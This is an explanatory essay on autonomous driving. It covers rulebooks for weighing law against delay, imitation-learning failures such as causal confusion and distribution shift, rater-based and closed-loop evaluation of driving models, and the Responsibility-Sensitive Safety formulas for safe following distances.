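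Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. The first is that safety always takes priority. The second is that the car should act pragmatically where strict compliance with the law would harm comfort, efficiency or the environment, as long as safety is "fully maintained". The third is that compliance remains the default, but the car may depart from it within careful limits when a rule conflicts with a more important value.

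The study is useful for the reasons the experts gave, but it can't show how many of them favour overtaking, let alone how many cyclists do. The experts were mainly asked what the car would do, so the preferences come only from those who volunteered them. "Fully maintained" is also hard to satisfy, because crossing into the opposite lane always adds some risk. One expert similarly said that a car allowed no risk at all might never move.

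The formula from the delivery van example can show when the added risk is small. A cyclist keeps moving, so the car needs longer to get past. If the car travels at speed v, the cyclist at speed c, and the car has to gain a distance G to get from behind the cyclist to safely in front, the length of road it covers in the opposite lane is

L = vG/(v − c)

Suppose the car is doing 30 mph and has to gain 25 metres on a cyclist. If the cyclist is doing 15 mph, L is 50 metres. If oncoming traffic is also doing 30 mph and the stopping distance is still 23 metres, the car needs 123 metres of clear road. It needs 173 metres for a cyclist at 20 mph and 98 metres for one at 10 mph.

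British law makes a similar distinction. Rule 129 of the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, or a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. One expert mentioned this exception, which removes part of the conflict in Britain but doesn't cover a cyclist travelling at 15 mph.

A solid line can also indicate poor visibility, since highway engineers often paint one where a bend or the crest of a hill hides oncoming traffic. A driver who sees an empty lane may not see far enough ahead, so the lack of a visible passing zone in the scenario is a reason for caution. Before the vehicle crosses such a line, its software should determine how far ahead the oncoming lane is visible and whether that stretch is empty.

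### Rules in order of priority

Suryana and colleagues' guidelines imply an order of priority, but software needs a more exact one. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed specifying it with a rulebook. Each path the car could take gets a score under each rule for how badly it breaks that rule, with zero for full compliance. Designers then rank the rules, though they may leave some pairs unranked.

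One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. Following a lower rule more closely therefore can't make up for a worse score on a higher one, whereas if weighted penalties were simply added up, enough saved time could outweigh a danger to the cyclist.

Suppose the car behind the cyclist can see 150 metres of clear road and has three options. It can stay behind for another half mile, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the line. The Highway Code recommends leaving a cyclist at least 1.5 metres at up to 30 mph, and squeezing past would leave only half a metre. The scores, for rules in descending order of priority, are:

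| Rule | Stay behind | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have enough clear road (metres missing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the cyclist enough space (metres missing) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay on the right side of a solid line (metres driven across it) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Avoid delay (seconds lost) | 60 | 0 | 0 |

With this ranking, the car stays behind the cyclist, because squeezing past breaks the second rule and crossing the line breaks the third, and both rank above avoiding a minute's delay. If the designers swap the last two rules, the car crosses the line. If they don't rank those two against each other, neither staying behind nor crossing is better, and the software needs another way to choose.

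If only 100 metres of road are visible, crossing scores 23 on the first rule and loses under all of these rankings. So designers can disagree about how to rank the law and delay without putting the cyclist or oncoming traffic at risk.

However, if the designers swap the rules so that avoiding delay always outranks obeying the line, the car will cross it to save a single second. They could instead count only delay beyond, say, 30 seconds. At half its normal speed, the car loses one second for every two seconds it spends behind the cyclist, so a wait of more than a minute would justify crossing.

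The safety rule needs a threshold too. If its score were the probability of a collision, crossing would nearly always score slightly worse than staying behind, so the car would almost never cross. In the table, the score is zero once the car has enough clear road. Somebody still had to decide how much is enough, though a rulebook makes that decision visible.

Designers could use different rulebooks in different countries, with the exception for slow cyclists included in the British one. Who should approve the rankings is a separate question. *How should autonomous vehicles drive?* (Bin-Nun et al., 2022) treats the design of an automated driver as a matter of public policy as well as engineering. That seems right for deciding how to rank obeying the law against avoiding delay, because other road users bear part of the risk when a company lets its cars cross the line to pass a cyclist.

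### Does copying custom prevent crashes?

The main safety argument for following driving customs is that other people can predict what the car will do. *Understanding common human driving semantics for autonomous vehicles* argues that road users interpret and react to human-like driving more easily than to sudden braking or unexpected lane changes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making*, but they tested their method in a simulator, which can't show how real drivers would respond.

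Some crash data fit the argument. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò et al., 2017) covers 26 collisions involving test cars. Rear-end collisions were the most common type, usually with a human driver running into the automated car. Some of these drivers may have expected the car to keep going when it stopped or hesitated. But others may have been inattentive, and rear-end collisions are common among human drivers too. The reports can't establish that obeying the law caused these crashes.

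There is much stronger evidence that speeding, a common custom, can kill. NHTSA counted speeding as a factor in 11,775 American road deaths in 2023, about 29% of the total. This figure includes extreme speeding and driving too fast for the conditions, so it doesn't measure the risk of going 5 mph over the limit with the rest of the traffic.

The severity of the likely crashes matters as well. A driver who expects a rolling stop may hit a car that stops fully, but this is usually a low-speed bump between two vehicles. If a car rolls through and hits a cyclist its software missed, the cyclist has no bodywork for protection. Stopping fully at stop signs therefore looks like the better policy, even if it causes somewhat more collisions.

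A law-abiding car can also reduce the surprise by braking more gently. If it brakes from 30 mph at 3 metres per second squared, it stops in about 30 metres. At half that rate it needs 60 metres and takes nine seconds, so the driver behind has much longer to notice.

The choice is harder on a fast road, because a car that keeps to the limit may be slower than the traffic around it. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed thought automated cars should match the speed of traffic where keeping to the limit would increase the risk. The same expert said these cars should obey the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore them.

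These views are compatible if customs are judged by what they do. Developers have good reason to copy customs that coordinate people, such as taking turns at a narrow gap, because a car that ignores them causes confusion. They have little reason to copy customs that mainly save time by reducing safety margins, such as following too closely. Matching the speed of traffic does some of both. A developer who wants an exception for it could ask lawmakers to write one, as Britain has done for slow cyclists, so that other road users also know what to expect.

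## Learned driving policies in unfamiliar towns, weather and events

Automated cars often learn driving customs from recordings. In imitation learning, engineers train a driving policy to copy human drivers. They collect pairs of observations (what the sensors recorded) and actions (how the driver steered, accelerated or braked), then adjust a neural network until its output matches the recorded actions as closely as possible. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, uses only this copying. It is attractive because engineers don't have to write a rule for every situation, and human-driven cars can supply huge numbers of examples.

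Learned driving policies can run into trouble when situations differ from those in the training recordings, a difference engineers call distribution shift. A new town or unusual weather can cause it, and so can the policy's own mistakes, even on a street that appears in the recordings.

### How small mistakes grow

Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted towards the kerb. A policy trained on these recordings therefore has fewer examples of how to steer back after drifting by 20 centimetres. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings.

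Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake at any one step, measured in situations that the human driver reached, and let T be the number of steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost J satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

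The T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can lead to mistakes at every later step. For example, ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second gives T = 100. With ε = 0.01, the policy would make one mistake on average if mistakes had no aftereffects. Under the bound, it could make as many as 100, one at every step.

That is the worst case. A policy that never recovered from its first mistake would be wrong for about 37 of the 100 steps on average, and the figure is about 29 in a prediction task that Ross and colleagues cite, but both are still far more than one.

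Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers train a first policy on human driving and let it drive. For each situation the policy gets into, an expert supplies the action they would have taken. The engineers add these answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. At the end, they keep the policy that performs best. The dataset then includes the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

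With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in situations the policies themselves reach, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the later cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the same numbers give 1 instead of 100. But u is small only if the expert can recover quickly. If a mistake puts the car in a river, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

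DAgger is also awkward to use on real roads, because a half-trained policy has to get into dangerous situations before anyone can correct it. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes hurt no one.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo created the missing situations artificially instead. They had about 60 days of expert driving, or up to 30 million examples. Their network received a simplified overhead picture of the road and the objects on it, so it didn't have to learn to detect them itself. Even so, a policy trained only to copy the expert driving got stuck behind vehicles parked on narrow streets, or hit them.

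The researchers then altered some of the recorded paths by moving the car up to half a metre in each direction, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to where the human driver had ended up. They also added penalties for leaving the road or overlapping another road user, because the recordings contained no collisions and copying them taught the network to avoid collisions only indirectly. For a random half of the training examples, they scored the network on these penalties but not on how closely it copied the driver.

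Bansal and colleagues tested the models in simulation. In 20 approaches to a bend with the car out of position, the version trained only to imitate human drivers never recovered, and the final model always did. In 20 approaches to a parked car, the earlier versions hit it about half the time and the final model hit it 10% of the time. Some of those approaches left too little time to steer around the parked car. The final model also drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues considered it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. It could become too aggressive in rare situations, for example when passing a slow vehicle.

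### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict human driving accurately by relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard in the recordings can use the light to predict the braking. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the car doesn't brake when it should. If engineers cover the dashboard in the images, the network has to rely on other cues, such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

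The driver's previous action is a more common false cue. Suppose a driver changes pedal input once every five seconds and the car records ten frames a second. A policy that always repeats the previous action would match the driver in 49 out of 50 frames, but it would never begin to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

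De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a realistic video game, where researchers trained two driving policies that differed only in whether they received the car's past positions. The policy with this history was better at predicting held-out recordings of human driving, which is the usual test. But when the policies drove, it had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3).

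Bansal and colleagues describe the same danger at stop signs. A network might learn to stop only if the car has already been slowing down, and then never stop when it drives by itself. They removed the past motion from half of their examples to force the network to use other cues. They ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without the stop signs, and the car behaved correctly in all.

This kind of experiment, changing one thing and watching the response, can separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. De Haan and colleagues applied it more generally by training a network that could work with any subset of its inputs. They tried different subsets by driving or by querying an expert, and kept the one that worked best. However, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* points out that they demonstrated this in simplified environments where they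 had added the false cue themselves.

The problem remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known form of it has needed its own fix, apart from the resource-intensive option of querying an expert, as DAgger does. It also reports that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. In the set-up the paper analyses, copying an input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

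### A new town is harder than new weather

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, let researchers test these weaknesses without endangering anyone. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built two small towns and trained policies in only one of them, in four kinds of weather. They compared an imitation policy, trained on about 14 hours of human driving, with a modular system that had separate perception and a rule-based planner, and with a reinforcement learning policy, which learned by trial and error from a numerical reward.

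The table gives the percentage of trips completed in the hardest task, which was to cross town among other cars and pedestrians.

| | Familiar town and weather | New weather | New town | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Modular system | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

New weather made almost no difference to the imitation policy, while a new town halved its success rate. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the training, which included several kinds of weather but only one town. The new weather was also mild (cloudy daytime and light rain at sunset) and mainly changed how the streets looked, unlike the flood in San Antonio.

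These figures also overstate how well the policies drove, because a trip counted as a success if the car arrived in time, even if it had hit something, and the policies could ignore traffic lights and speed limits. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter test in the same simulator, which ended the trip as a failure after any substantial collision. In the familiar town, the paper's best policy completed 97% of trips on empty streets but only 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it completed 90% and 24%, so dense traffic lowered the success rate more than the new town and weather did.

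More training data didn't reliably produce better policies. Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. The extra hours came from the same small town and mostly repeated ordinary driving, so they added little variety. The policies also reacted better to common car models and colours than to unusual ones.

As the amount of training data grew, so did the share of failures caused by the "inertia problem", in which a stopped car fails to set off again. A stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary, for example at a red light, so a policy may wrongly learn that low speed means no acceleration. Errors in the demonstrations don't explain these failures, because the demonstrations came from a programmed driver that had full information about the simulated town and avoided collisions.

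Chance in training also affected how well policies drove. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random seed (which sets the starting values and the order of the examples). The success rate in traffic varied by up to 42%. Of two policies they examined closely, one had more collisions and the other often stopped for no reason. A test of one trained policy may therefore be a poor guide to how the next version will drive, even if the developers have changed nothing on purpose.

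How well a learned driving policy handles a new town depends on how much the town differs from those it was trained in. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019), a policy trained in one American-style simulated town did about as well in another American-style town as a policy with more varied training, but it performed very poorly in a European-style town.

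Recent experiments with real recordings also suggest that learned driving policies do worse in unfamiliar cities. Many of these experiments use nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. *CityGen* (2026) explains that the standard test uses both cities for training and evaluation, so it doesn't measure how models perform in an unfamiliar one. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for a model trained only on Boston. The model's average distance from the human driver's path was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its predicted collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts.

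Letting the model adapt while in use recovered 8% to 46% of the lost performance on collisions, depending on the district. Another approach is to train the policy for the new city in advance. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a method called NOMAD adapted a Singapore policy to Boston and Pittsburgh without any recordings from either city. It used the same reward function for every city, and the adapted policies did much better than the original.

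Driving policies with narrow training can still perform very poorly in unfamiliar towns. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares three policies that learned in one CARLA town and then drove in four others. On average, they completed between 6% and 14% of their trips in the new towns. The policy with the lowest success rate also had the slowest collisions, at about 5 km/h compared with 11 km/h for the others. These research models had a tiny fraction of the data that a robotaxi company can collect in a city before it carries passengers. We can infer little from these results about how well Waymo's cars would drive in a new city, but they help explain why a company would prepare for each one.

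### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

It would help if driving software could detect the scenes its policy can't handle. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several models on the same kind of driving, each to score a possible path by how likely an expert would be to take it. The scores are similar on familiar roads. The models have little shared evidence about unfamiliar scenes, so their scores tend to differ there, and a large variance is a warning that the scene may be unfamiliar.

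The car can also use these scores to choose a path. One version of the method finds the lowest score that any model gives each path, then picks the path whose lowest score is highest. If three models give one path 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, and give another 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the car takes the second. Two models score the first path much higher, but the third gives it almost no chance of being what an expert would do.

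Filos and colleagues trained their models in one CARLA town and tested them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns, which that town lacked. Two earlier methods scored almost perfectly on a standard CARLA test but completed only 8% and 20% of the roundabout trips. The cautious version of the new method completed 42%. It also completed about 87% of the trips on hills and on odd turns, compared with 70% and 74% respectively for the better of the earlier methods. Disagreement between the models also gave useful warning of a crash four seconds ahead.

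In another version, the car requests a demonstration when its models disagree by more than a threshold, and the models learn from that demonstration. Success rates rose with the number of demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues warn that a model updated this way may forget what it learned earlier.

The method is a clear improvement, but 42% is far too low for a real roundabout. Agreement among the models also doesn't guarantee safety. If a false cue runs through all the training data, every model may learn it and agree on the wrong path.

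### Rare scenes and human ratings

Rare events are a distribution shift that happens within a familiar city. Engineers call them the "long tail", the many kinds of event that are each very uncommon but together common enough to matter. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo collected them for a public dataset. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, software picked out 6,888 miles of possible rare events, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the miles driven.

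The dataset contains 4,021 such scenes, most of them 20 seconds long. They include flooded roads, construction closures, people in uniform directing traffic, and emergency vehicles blocking the way, all of which have caused trouble for robotaxis. Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* lists stranger ones, such as a flock of birds, a fallen scooter and a car driving against traffic at 70 mph. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a simple instruction such as "go left", and must produce a path for the next five seconds.

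Researchers have traditionally scored such a path by its average distance from the recorded car's path. This works badly when several actions are acceptable. Suppose a car travelling at 25 mph approaches the fallen scooter, and the recorded driver moves 3 metres to the left and keeps going. One model brakes and stops safely in its lane, so after five seconds it is about 30 metres behind the recorded car. Another drives straight over the scooter but scores far better, because it is never more than 3 metres from the recorded path.

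The same measure can distort training. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average squared distance from their paths goes down the middle, into the obstacle.

Xu and colleagues instead propose the rater feedback score. Trained raters find the moment when the unusual event first becomes visible and choose three different paths, including at least one good one, from a set proposed by software. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults.

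A model's path is then compared with all three after three seconds and again after five. If it is close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's score, s. Otherwise it gets

s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is its distance from the rated path as a multiple of the permitted distance. At 25 mph or more, a path may differ by 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and by 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. At twice the permitted distance, only a tenth of the score is left. The model gets the best of the three results, averaged over the two times, and never less than 4.

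If raters gave the swerve around the scooter 10 points, stopping 9 and driving straight on 2, the model that stopped would get 9 and the model that hit the scooter would get the minimum score of 4. These scores are much closer to what most people would call good driving. Among the first 19 entries on Waymo's leaderboard, distance and rater score were only loosely related. One model was among the best by distance but had a much lower rater score than most.

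The score can still miss large differences in safety. Suppose the best-rated path leaves a cyclist the 1.5 metres that the Highway Code recommends. A path 1 metre closer leaves only half a metre but gets the same 10 points, because it is within the tolerance. The deductions also treat safety faults as interchangeable with other faults. Before any extra deduction, a path with one safety fault gets 8, the same as a path that brakes needlessly and hesitates, whereas a rulebook that ranked safety first would place the path with the safety fault lower.

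Average scores also hide failures. A model that scored 9 in four scenes out of five and the minimum of 4 in the fifth would average 8. The minimum is ambiguous, because a path gets it either for being dangerous or for being sensible but unlike anything the raters considered. The raters can also see what other road users did next, so they may approve of a risky choice that happened to work.

The best models average about 8. Many of them are vision-language-action models, which build on a language model and can write out their reasoning before they produce a path. One such model, Poutine, scored 7.99, the best of the 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe. By October 2026 the highest published score was 8.14, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), and it came from a model trained for a different vehicle and set of cameras.

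Progress on this measure has been slow, and it is not clear how much of it comes from reasoning. Three reasoning models in the 2025 comparison scored between 7.56 and 7.99, while a small model with no language ability scored 7.54. Poutine also used the rater score as its reward in training. Another of the three used distance from the recorded path, gained less from its training and scored lowest of the three. Training on a better measure of good driving may have mattered as much as reasoning. *NativeDrive* (2026) reports 7.86 without reinforcement learning, so such a reward isn't essential for a fairly high score.

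### Tests in which the car's mistakes have consequences

The rater score is limited, however good the ratings, because it is an "open-loop" test, in which the model proposes a path but the recording continues unchanged. In a "closed-loop" test, the simulated car follows the path, and the next scene depends on where it ends up. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests cannot measure interaction with other road users, recovery from mistakes or the accumulating errors that Ross and colleagues analysed.

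Bansal and colleagues had already found that closeness to recorded human driving can be a misleading measure. Their plain imitation model followed the recorded human paths more closely than their final model did, but it drove far worse in simulation.

Researchers have since developed tests that fall between the two. NAVSIM takes real recordings and simulates the car's proposed path for a few seconds, while other road users move as recorded. It scores the path on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that such scores can predict closed-loop results better than path distance does, but that model rankings still sometimes reverse.

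*Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its method scored 90.5 on NAVSIM, where human drivers scored 94.8, but successfully completed 31% of the routes on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes Bench2Drive's 220 routes as each built around one difficult situation, so the test is much harder than an average drive. Other methods may do better on Bench2Drive, but this method's result there could not have been predicted from its NAVSIM score.

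Another system has passed the human score on NAVSIM. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy that learned by reinforcement instead of copying people and scored 95.8 when given the exact positions of everything around it. A camera-based model trained from it also beat the human score. A higher score doesn't mean that the policy is safer than the human drivers. They got full or almost full marks for everything except progress, where they scored 87.5. The policy scored very slightly lower than they did on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, so its lead must come from making more progress. Whether that is better driving depends on why the people were slower, which the score doesn't take into account.

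Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses, because the simulated drivers may not behave like real ones and a policy can exploit quirks of the test. *Comfortably Stuck* cites research in which policies given a target point to drive towards learned to steer by following it, which is another false cue.

### Lack of skill and the wrong goal

A policy may drive badly because it lacks skill or because its training did not express the right goal. To tell which, one can imagine a policy that does exactly what the training rewards in every situation. If that policy would drive well, the goal is right and the real policy lacks skill. The roundabout failures and the brake-light mistake both show a lack of skill, because a policy that perfectly copied a good driver would get round the roundabouts and brake for the pedestrian.

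In other cases, even a policy that copied its training drivers perfectly would drive badly. According to *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), the drivers recorded in CARLA tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A policy that copied them would run red lights even in the town where it was trained. Similarly, a policy that copied ordinary American drivers, many of whom speed, would learn to speed.

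Most remedies help with either missing skill or a wrong goal, but not both. More data can supply missing skill if it contains new situations, as the experience with 10 and 100 hours of driving suggests, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal. For example, if most drivers roll through stop signs, a larger dataset teaches the policy to do so more consistently.

Simulation can help with both. A policy can practise on situations that nobody has recorded and learn from its own mistakes, and developers can penalise behaviour they don't want. But the developers have to choose the penalties, and a policy can satisfy one goal while failing at the others. In CARLA's new town, the reinforcement learning policy drove further between collisions with pedestrians than the other two (2.6 km, compared with 1.9 and 1.4), perhaps because its penalty for hitting them was large, but it completed only 2% of its trips.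 When a simulator is used for several cities, a single reward function like NOMAD's can teach a policy to cope with new streets, but it can't by itself account for differences between cities in when people expect a car to yield.

Reasoning models mainly add skill. A language model has general knowledge about floods and police officers, so it may need fewer driving examples of either. In principle, developers could also use one to correct the goal by describing a local rule in words, but this works only if the words affect the driving. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites evidence that similar models for robot arms are largely insensitive to changes in their instructions, possibly because the images influence their output more than the text does.

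Uncertainty estimates can help a car detect when it lacks the skill to handle a situation, so that it can slow down or request help, but they don't directly improve its driving. They also don't protect against a wrong goal. If a set of models is trained on drivers who all speed, every model will choose speeding with high confidence. Requests for help can also overwhelm the staff, as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

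Hand-written checks are the most direct way to correct a goal. A rule that the car must stop at a red light works even if every recorded driver ignored it, and a formula such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can reject a learned policy's path if it comes too close to another car. Checks can also catch some mistakes caused by a lack of skill. But they cover only situations their designers foresaw, and an overly simple check can be harmful. Xu and colleagues point out that a heavy penalty for leaving the road would count against a car that swerved partly off it to avoid a crash.

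Most checks also depend on perception, which usually relies on learned models too. In the CARLA experiments, the modular system's rule-based planner performed well when perception worked and failed completely otherwise.

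## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: safe distance written as a formula

A hand-written check that rejects a path for coming too close to another car needs an exact definition of "too close". *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed one as part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They argued that test driving alone could not prove a car safe enough. They estimated that human driving leads to one fatal accident per million hours, and assumed that society would expect machines to be 1,000 times safer. Testing a car to that standard would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

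They wanted rules that engineers could verify mathematically in advance. Their five rules interpret the "duty of care", a legal principle under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when cutting in.
3. Treat right of way as "given, not taken".
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
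5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

RSS turns these into safe distances and a "proper response", a set of limits on how a car may accelerate, brake and steer once a distance becomes unsafe. A road user who breaks those limits before a crash is responsible for it. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) states the company's belief that a car following the five rules "will never cause an accident". The car could still be in an accident that someone else causes, for example if another driver swerves into it while it is in the middle lane of a busy motorway.

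### The following distance

The first rule concerns a car following another in the same lane. If the front car is travelling at speed u and suddenly brakes as hard as RSS assumes it can, at a rate B, it stops after a distance of u²/(2B).

The rear car is travelling at v and takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case it is accelerating at a rate a during that time, so it covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + ρa. It then brakes at b, the least braking it must apply, and covers another (v + ρa)²/(2b). The gap has to make up the difference between the two cars' totals:

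d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

The table applies this to two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a at 2 m/s² throughout.

| | ρ (s) | b (m/s²) | B (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 1 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 m |
| Wet road | 1 | 2 | 4 | 92 m |
| Dry road, faster response and stronger braking | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 22 m |

On the dry road, the rear car needs 81.5 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe gap is 56.5 metres. Halving both braking rates doubles both braking distances, and the gap grows to 92 metres. A rear car that responds in half a second and brakes at a rate of at least 6 m/s² needs a gap of only 22 metres on the dry road, or 1.1 seconds of travel.

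The formula gives an exact distance for each set of parameters, but it has no term for rain, worn tyres or local habits. These affect the distance only through ρ, a, b and B, so somebody has to know that the road is wet before choosing the values for a wet road. Even then, the two cars may have different grip. If the rear car is on a wet patch and the front car is on a dry one, b is 2, B is 8, and the safe distance is 117 metres.

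*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines this problem. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, supported the project. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, the calculated safe following distance ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. The longest distance is for a car on ice behind one that can stop almost at once. Always keeping that distance would make a car useless on a dry summer road, but the shortest distance would be dangerous almost anywhere.

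One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry motorway" or "hill with possible ice", each with its own limits on the parameters. Engineers can then prove that the distance is safe within each one. The car may still pick the wrong domain, but it can use indirect evidence to choose. For example, it could switch to the ice settings before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it hasn't detected any ice.

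### Why the rear car doesn't hit the front car

The proof uses induction, showing that each stretch of driving begins safely and leads to another that does too. The car sets off only when the gap is safe. While the gap stays safe, there can be no collision. If it becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds and must then brake at b or harder. The distance formula guarantees that the car can stop in time even if the front car brakes at B to a standstill.

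The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe. Either way, the next stretch of driving begins with a safe gap, so the same argument applies to it.

This proof requires only bounds on what other road users might do, not predictions of what they will do. The car can also calculate its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to allow these separate calculations. For example, RSS does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because the car in front might force it to brake at the same moment.

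The second rule uses a similar formula for sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe, and the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. Two cars side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one drifts towards the other, the response is to stop the sideways movement. If one car gets too close behind another in the same lane, the response is to brake.

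*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the rule for safe following distance in KeYmaera X, software that checks proofs about moving systems. The method also carries the proof over from the mathematical model to program code, which removes one source of error. It can't establish that the proof's assumptions hold on a real road.

Those assumptions are that the front car never brakes harder than B or rolls backwards, and that the rear car can always brake at b. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a boulder that falls in front of the leading car and stops it far more abruptly than its brakes could. In the dry-road example, a car following at the approved 56.5 metres would then hit the leading car at about 32 mph.

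Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. The 2017 derivation assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is required to. If the values in the dry-road example are swapped, so that b is 8 and B is 4, the formula gives a safe distance of only 1.25 metres. At that distance, the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's, but the cars would collide before reaching those points because the rear car is faster for the first 2.5 seconds. The rear car needs 7.5 metres to avoid a collision. The corrected formula takes the larger of the two distances.

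### Right of way and hidden road users

Under the third rule, having priority doesn't entitle a car to drive into someone who fails to yield. If a car is stuck in a junction when the lights change, a driver with a green light and enough distance to stop must wait for it. Likewise, a car must brake for a pedestrian who steps out against a red signal if it can still stop, but it isn't responsible for hitting one who steps out too close for it to stop. It may therefore keep to its normal speed when passing a person waiting at the kerb.

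The fourth rule is harder to formalise because the car has to respond to people it can't see. If the car had to assume that a vehicle might come round a blind corner at any speed, it could never pull out. RSS therefore lets the car assume a maximum speed for whatever is hidden, which can depend on the place and on who has priority. The car can also assume a limit on sideways movement, so it doesn't have to expect a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car to jump out.

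How much this matters can be calculated for a child behind a parked van. Suppose the child would take τ seconds to reach the car's path after coming into view. If the car is closer than vτ at that moment, it gets past first. Otherwise it has to stop, and the hardest case is when it is exactly vτ away. Ignoring the car's length and any acceleration, it can stop in time if vρ + v²/(2b) is no more than vτ, which means

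v ≤ 2b(τ − ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.5 seconds, b is 6 m/s², and the child is 1.5 metres from the car's path. The car can drive at up to 27 mph if the child walks at 1 metre per second. The limit falls to 13 mph if the child moves at 1.5 metres per second, and no speed is low enough if the child runs at 3 metres per second.

People don't drive as if a child were about to run out from behind every van, and traffic would stop if they did. Koopman and colleagues suggest basing the assumption about whether a child might appear on the evidence. A child is unlikely to appear in the middle of the night and more likely to appear when other children are nearby, and a ball rolling into the street is a reason to slow to a crawl. This is closer to how a careful person drives, but it requires the kind of judgement that RSS was meant to avoid.

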